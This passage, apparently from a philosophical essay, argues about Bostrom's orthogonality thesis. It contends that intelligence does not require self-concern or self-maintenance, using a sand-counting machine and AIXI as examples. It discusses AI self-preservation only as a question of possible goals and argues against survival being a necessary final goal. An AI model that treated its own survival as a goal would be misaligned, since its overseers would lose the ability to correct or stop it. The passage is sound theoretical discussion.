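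If the third row were correct, very little of the thesis would remain true. A sand-counter of this kind could choose between two plans based on sand only if they were equally safe, which would hardly ever happen in an uncertain world. The third row also has the least support. The arguments from self-production do not establish that survival has to be a final goal, let alone the overriding one, and the octopus is a counterexample among living things.

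Bostrom defends the thesis as a claim about what is possible in principle, rather than what is possible under physical law. To limit that version, a defender of the self-concern view would have to show that a highly intelligent agent with no regard for its own survival is a contradiction. This is very hard to believe, because the mathematics that describes the idealised agent that seeks death is consistent. The self-concern claim therefore does not limit Bostrom's version of the thesis.

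The claim that physical law makes self-maintenance necessary for intelligence is easier to refute with evidence. That evidence has to come from real machines, because no computer could run AIXI, the best-known idealised agent of this kind. The AI mathematics of 2026 shows that the laws of physics allow research-level reasoning without self-maintenance. It may still be true that no physical system can work out for itself what matters in an unfamiliar situation unless it also maintains itself. A sand-counting machine with that ability would then have to repair itself to go on counting, but its designers could still make it care about the sand.
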